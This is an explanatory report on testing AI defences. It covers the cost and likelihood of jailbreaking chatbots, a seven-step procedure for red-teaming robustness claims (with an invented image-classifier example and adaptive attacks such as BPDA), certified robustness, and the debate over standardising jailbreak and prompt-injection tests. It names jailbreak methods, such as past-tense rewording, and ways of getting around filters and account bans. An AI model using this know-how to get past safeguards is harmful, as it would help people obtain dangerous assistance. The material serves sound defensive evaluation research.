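If p = 0.1%, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. The table compares this hypothetical rate with two that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured for requests about chemical weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of a break within one attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026.

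| Independent attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 1.4% | p = 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1% | 13% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A success rate that looks negligible for one attempt can therefore be dangerous when attempts are cheap. But real attempts are not independent, because an attack that the filters always block will fail however often it is repeated. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests have a 1% chance of getting through each time and the rest never do. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen request succeed only about 10% of the time, compared with 63% if every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance.

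Gray Swan's contest totals show how strong this dependence can be. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants (26%) had any successes, and they averaged 133 each. If every attempt had been independent with the same chance of success, almost anyone who made 1,260 attempts would have had at least one. Some of this gap is probably because a few people made far more attempts than others, but skill and the reuse of working methods also matter.

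Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. The search attacks on language-model defences used each failure to improve the next attempt, so their chance of success rose over time. Assuming a constant success rate per attempt would underestimate such an attacker.

Account bans add a cost that grows with the number of failures. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the provider bans an account after 20 attempts, each account has about a 2% chance of success. An attacker who can keep opening accounts needs an average of 1,000 attempts, spread over about 50 accounts. At 5 cents per attempt and $10 per account (both invented), the bans raise the expected cost from $50 to about $550. An attacker who can't get a second account is limited to the 2% chance. Bans do less against someone who practises on another model first and arrives with an attack that works.

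FAR.AI's formula has no term for new accounts or for the attacker's time. It also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so the true cost for a beginner could be much higher than $58.

### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's test used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, but they left them out because running them across so many combinations would cost too much. The $14,200 lower bound therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who uses adaptive methods. The twelve language-model defences described earlier looked strong until attackers adapted to them, which is a good reason not to treat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as secure.

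The test also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. An attacker might pay $58 for instructions that don't work. But Timm and colleagues cite recent research finding that jailbreaking reduces a model's abilities less as models improve, so defenders can't rely on such errors.

Finding an attack can be expensive, but reusing it costs almost nothing. The old DeepSeek jailbreak took its discoverer some effort, but everyone who saw the post could use it in 15 minutes. The price of breaking a safeguard therefore holds only until someone shares a working method or the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

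An attacker can also choose among models. Raising the cost of breaking Claude from $14,000 to $1 million would do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok for $58. The increase would matter more if the strongest model could give help that the others couldn't.

Testers' access also limits what they can find. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and that the cost of running large tests is rising. If testers have time to try only half as many combinations and none of them works, FAR.AI's lower bound on the price falls by about half, even though the model is no weaker.

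## A procedure for testing against unforeseen attacks

Testers rarely have time for every attack, so it makes sense to start with quick tests that expose gross errors and leave the slow ones for later. The seven steps below come mainly from the checklist of Carlini and colleagues, who included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several published tests. They warn that a useless defence could pass every item and that some of the strongest defences fail at least one, so the checklist can't replace careful thought about the particular defence.

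The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how the results fit together. An image classifier with ten classes uses a cleaning step that adds random noise to each image and then removes it in 50 rounds of small corrections. The developers claim that this defence withstands L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, and they report 62% accuracy under PGD.

### 1. Fix the threat model and the defence

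The developers first state the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. NIST's taxonomy lists powers to rule in or out: control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the inputs at test time or the source code, and the ability to query the model. In the invented example, the developers assume an attacker who wants the model to give any wrong label, can change only the inputs, and knows everything except which noise the cleaning step will draw.

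They then hand over a frozen copy of the system, so that they can't adjust it in response to the test. Carlini and colleagues ask for the code, the trained weights and a single command that runs the whole defence. When Athalye and his co-authors re-tested the 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

The tester also measures accuracy on clean images, which is 88% here. For a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the tester should plot how many attacks the detector catches against how many clean inputs it wrongly rejects.

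This step exposes claims that no experiment could contradict, but it can't show whether real attackers will behave as the developers assume. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using optimisation.

### 2. Run strong gradient attacks

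The tester runs PGD through the cleaning step and the network together, with several step sizes and at least ten random starts per image. Other gradient attacks should work differently from PGD, and at least one should differ from any attack used in training. The invented defence keeps the 62% accuracy its developers reported, even when the tester doubles the number of steps.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend attacking the same model without its defence. Here PGD reduces the undefended network's accuracy to 4%, so the attack program works. The cleaning step must account for the defended model's 58-point higher accuracy, either because it stops attacks or because it keeps PGD from finding attacks that would succeed.

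Strong gradient attacks expose defences that seemed robust only because their developers stopped the attack too early or attacked just one part of the system. They can't detect gradient masking, even with twice as many steps, because masked gradients can make the attack converge on a wrong result that further steps don't change.

*Auto-ART*, a program that automates robustness tests, tries to detect masking before it runs its main attacks. It computes two numbers:

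RDI = (d_between − d_within) / d_between

FOSC = average over images of ‖∇ₓL‖₂

RDI compares the average distance between classes inside the network with the average spread within a class. It needs no attack and takes about 12 seconds of processor time per model, against 360 for AutoAttack. The two methods ranked ten CIFAR-10 models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The program flags a model if it finds at least two of three signs of masking: an average gradient size (FOSC) above 0.1, a large gap between white-box and black-box results, and gradients that change a lot when noise is added.

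The full screening stage detected 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients. This result is probably optimistic, because the FOSC threshold was chosen using the same setups. A check for large gradients could also miss a common kind of masking, in which gradients are close to zero. RDI and FOSC can help a tester decide which models to examine first, but a good result from them is weak evidence of robustness.

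### 3. Run gradient-free and transfer attacks

The tester next runs one attack that uses the model's scores, one that uses only its labels, and a transfer attack. For the transfer attack, Carlini and colleagues advise using a substitute model as similar to the target as possible and building examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

Square Attack lowers the invented defence's accuracy to 48%, compared with 62% under PGD. Of the 1,000 test images, it succeeds on 170 where PGD failed. PGD is therefore missing many adversarial examples within the budget, probably because of masking. Examples transferred from the bare network lower accuracy to 51%, which supports the same conclusion.

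Random defences can also interfere with gradient-free attacks. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the noise to a single draw, checking that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restoring the randomness. Square Attack still leaves the model with 37% accuracy when the noise is fixed, so some other part of the cleaning step must be hampering the attack.

The tester can also try a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images, which should find nothing that the other attacks missed. But all of these attacks can miss the same examples, so their agreement doesn't prove that the remaining images are safe.

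### 4. Raise the budget until accuracy collapses

The tester repeats the attacks with larger changes:

| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62% | 59% | 56% | 54% | 53% |
| Square Attack | 48% | 24% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

At a perturbation size of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image grey, so true accuracy can't exceed the 10% expected from guessing. At least 43 of the 53 percentage points of accuracy measured under PGD are therefore due to the attack failing. Even without Square Attack, the nearly flat PGD curve would have shown that something was wrong.

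This step catches an attack that has stopped working, but it can't show that an attack is strong at the budget that matters. Square Attack's curve falls to zero as it should, but the attack misses most of the adversarial examples that an expert later finds at 8/255.

After confirming that the attack breaks the undefended language model, a tester can raise the number of queries instead of the budget.

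### 5. Add kinds of change kept from the developers

Someone other than the developers chooses several new kinds of change and keeps them secret until the defence is frozen. For image defences that claim general robustness, Carlini and colleagues suggest rotations and shifts, common corruptions and increasingly strong random noise, and they warn developers not to train on these tests. Rotations and shifts are particularly useful because the tester can try every combination on a grid, so masked gradients can't hide a failure.

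The invented defence has 46% accuracy against the worst rotation and shift for each image, and 71% against elastic warping. The warping attack follows gradients, so the tester should not trust the 71% figure. Neither result refutes the developers' claim about L-infinity changes, but the rotation result matters to a buyer whose opponents can rotate images.

Testing with held-out attacks can reveal a defence that works only against the changes its developers had in mind, but it provides limited evidence about everything else. If a tester drew ten kinds of attack at random from a large pool and all ten failed, up to 26% of the pool could still work, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random. The held-out set loses its value once the developers see the results, because they can train against it.

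*Auto-ART* tested ten RobustBench models under three norms. Average accuracy was 12.3 points lower than L-infinity accuracy, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy was therefore 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract reports it as 23.5. All six attacks in this experiment are public and gradient-based, so they don't replace attacks kept from the developers.

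### 6. Commission adaptive attacks

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures, which attackers search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The tester gives the code, the weights and all earlier results to AI agents and to human experts. The two groups work separately, and each first tries to explain why the standard attacks failed. Agents are cheap enough to run first, though they tend to recombine known methods.

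In the example, an agent notices the random noise and averages the gradient over 30 draws at each step, which lowers accuracy to 22%. A human expert also notices that the 50 rounds of correction barely change the image. She computes gradients as if those rounds did nothing (the BPDA method), which lowers accuracy to 9%.

The agent's result shows that the noise had misled the earlier attacks, and the expert's result shows that the correction loop had too. The whole system keeps at most 9% accuracy, so the cleaning step provides at most 9 points of real robustness, compared with the 58 that PGD had suggested.

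Adaptive attacks expose weaknesses specific to one design, but an attack may fail only because the attacker lacked skill or time. If the expert had stopped at 45%, the tester would not have known how much of that figure was due to the defense and how much to the expert's limits.

NIST also calls for strong adaptive attacks, and notes that published defences have often been tested only against weak attackers. NIST provides a taxonomy and guidance, but no fixed procedure or pass mark. *Auto-ART* uses "adaptive" to mean choosing attacks from its library based on earlier results. That can save time, but it is different from studying a defence and designing an attack for it.

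### 7. Report the worst case for each input

The tester scores each image against all the attacks within the budget together:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy under this attack | Accuracy under all attacks so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| PGD | 62% | 62% |
| Square Attack | 48% | 45% |
| Transfer from the bare network | 51% | 43% |
| AI agent's attack | 22% | 20% |
| Expert's attack | 9% | 7% |

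The main result is 7%. The tester reports the kept-back changes separately, because they fall outside the developers' claim, and adds the curves from step 4. The report should also include the agents' fees and the expert's hours, so readers can judge how much effort went into the attacks. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of near-identical ones.

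Scoring each image by its most damaging attack can reveal weaknesses that earlier tests missed. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity used this method with ten attacks to test models that label every pixel of an image. Several models trained on equal shares of clean and attacked images had been reported as robust, but under the ten attacks they labelled at most 0.51% of pixels correctly, compared with 88% to 93% on clean images. No single attack was the most damaging to every model.

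Their results also show that a sound set of attacks can't make up for a poor choice of score. On one dataset, models trained entirely on attacked images still labelled 39% to 48% of pixels correctly, but pixel accuracy gives little weight to small objects. When scored on how well predicted and true regions overlap in each image, the same models fell from 34% to 37% without attack to 11% to 13% under attack.

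*Auto-ART* reports worst-case results too, but it also combines several measurements into one security score:

S = 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average attack success rate) + 0.2 × certified share

An average is a bad choice here because adding weak attacks raises it. If accuracy means accuracy on clean images and the certified share is zero, the invented defence scores 0.53 with the five attacks in the table. Adding five attacks that never succeed would raise the score to 0.64 but leave the per-input worst case at 7%.

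### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

All seven steps produce an upper bound on robustness. A certificate provides a lower bound by proving that no change within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input:

g(x) = the class that f most often gives to x + η, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

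Here f is the original classifier, g is the smoothed one, and each number in the input gets independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that f gives the most common class, and suppose p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the answer can't change within an L2 distance of:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed radius is 0.32 if the model gives 90% of an input's noisy copies the same label, and 0.58 if it gives 99% the same label.

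The proof works by finding the worst possible classifier. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. This does the most damage if the region where f gives the winning class ends at a flat boundary, at right angles to the movement. In that case, the winning class's probability falls to:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

For a boundary of any other shape, it falls by no more than this, so the class keeps its majority as long as r is smaller than the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

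The guarantee covers every change smaller than R, whether an attacker finds it with gradients, by search or by a method nobody has invented yet. It doesn't extend beyond R, because a classifier with the flat boundary would change its answer just past that distance, and p alone isn't enough to tell whether the actual classifier is like that or much more robust.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection against L-infinity changes of only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. A rotation or a layer of snow can easily exceed the L2 radius. Because a stable answer can still be wrong, certified accuracy counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly with a large enough radius.

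Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the tester classifies n noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit for p. Even if every copy gets the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, the largest certifiable radius is then 0.38 with 100 copies, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 100,000. A small certified radius may therefore be due to a small sample. *Auto-ART* offers a choice of 100 or 1,000 copies.

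Measured robustness should be higher than certified robustness. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found this in every comparison, with gaps of up to 30 points. The size of the gaps is hard to interpret because the measured figures cover only inputs that the model classified correctly without attack, while the certified figures cover all inputs. The attacks were also transferred from a substitute model, so stronger attacks might have narrowed the gaps.

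Smoothing works poorly unless the network has learned to handle noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an earlier method that uses uniform noise to give L1 guarantees. At an L1 radius of 0.5, that method certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on noisy images and 10.2% with an ordinary one. At a radius of 3, it certified 29.2% with the noise-trained network. The paper reports that its own method achieves higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and computes certificates almost ten times as fast.

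### Current certified results

Another kind of certificate needs no noise. If a network's output can never change by more than K times the L2 distance that its input moves, K is a Lipschitz bound. For a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x), the guaranteed radius is:

R = |f(x)| / K

If the output is 0.8 and K = 2, the input must move by at least 0.4 before the output can reach zero, where the answer flips. This guarantee is certain, while one from smoothing has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

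The difficulty is finding a small K for a deep network. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a valid K, but often one far too large to be useful. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built networks from operations that preserve or shrink distances, so that K is 1 for the whole network. These are their best certified accuracies at each L2 radius:

| Data | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
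|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a small radius | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for a large radius | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These are the best results so far for Lipschitz-based methods, and the ImageNet result required a network with two billion parameters. Performance was still improving as the networks grew, so larger ones may do better.

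Certified accuracy is still far below the accuracy measured under attack. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench kept 87.28% accuracy under L2 attacks of radius 0.5, while Hu and colleagues could certify only 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. The two models differ, so the gap doesn't show how many adversarial examples the attacks missed. On ImageNet, certification also greatly reduces accuracy on clean images, to 57.0%, compared with 91.0% for the best undefended model.

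### The dispute over standardisation

A certificate requires exact definitions of what the attacker may do and what counts as an error. Chatbots and agents often lack both definitions, and researchers disagree about how far to simplify the problem to make it measurable.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues for simpler tests. A typical jailbreak test combines a varied set of harmful requests, an attack that optimises a rough substitute for the real goal, and a language model that judges the answers. Each part adds errors, and a new version of the judge can change the result even if the defence stays the same. The paper recommends starting instead with narrow goals that a program can check, such as making a model use a slur.

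One proposal would fix a basic weakness of attack tests, which is that a failed attack doesn't show whether a successful input exists. A developer trains a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret trigger, and the tester attacks the model to get the key. Because the tester knows that a successful input exists, a failure means that the attack didn't find it.

Schwinn and colleagues also want shared leaderboards, open models and access to versions of commercial models that don't change. Their strongest evidence is the history of image defences, in which researchers spent years building on results that later tests overturned. Simple problems would at least let researchers find such mistakes sooner.

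Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* why a standard test may miss the real problem. Researchers could agree that an attack on an image classifier succeeds if a change of at most 8/255 produces a wrong label, but for jailbreaks "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker can write anything. Even a rule that counts every input leading to harmful text would count a request to repeat a harmful passage, which reveals no new weakness.

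A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score by blocking exactly the answers the judge would flag. Commercial providers also change their models without notice, so a later tester may not be able to repeat the result. Defining the problem precisely doesn't guarantee progress either. Robustness to small image changes has been well defined for a decade and remains unsolved.

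The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schwinn and colleagues call the paper by Rando and colleagues complementary to their own. Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined sub-problems for research that aims at scientific understanding. For research on real security, they see value in attacks on vaguely defined problems if the possible harm is clear. They ask researchers to state which purpose each paper serves.

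It is harder to tell how much a simplified test reveals about a real system. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple problems could create false confidence. They mention that putting a harmful request in the past tense jailbroke most leading models. People found this weakness after automated attacks had missed it.

Later work has weakened one argument on each side. Schwinn and colleagues expected few outsiders to re-test language-model defences because the computing would cost too much. Within months, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve, and a later team estimated that repeating the main search attack would cost under $200 per defence. Rando and colleagues argue that worst-case security has barely improved, but the rising cost of breaking the best-protected chatbots suggests some progress. However, the largest test of that cost left out adaptive attacks.

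Prompt injection tests are also easier to standardise than jailbreak tests. A program can often check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money, so different laboratories can agree on what counts as success, whereas jailbreak tests still depend on judgements about harm. For both, testers could agree on how to state the threat model, which basic checks to run and which results to keep, while remaining free to choose their own adaptive attacks, much as RobustBench does for images.
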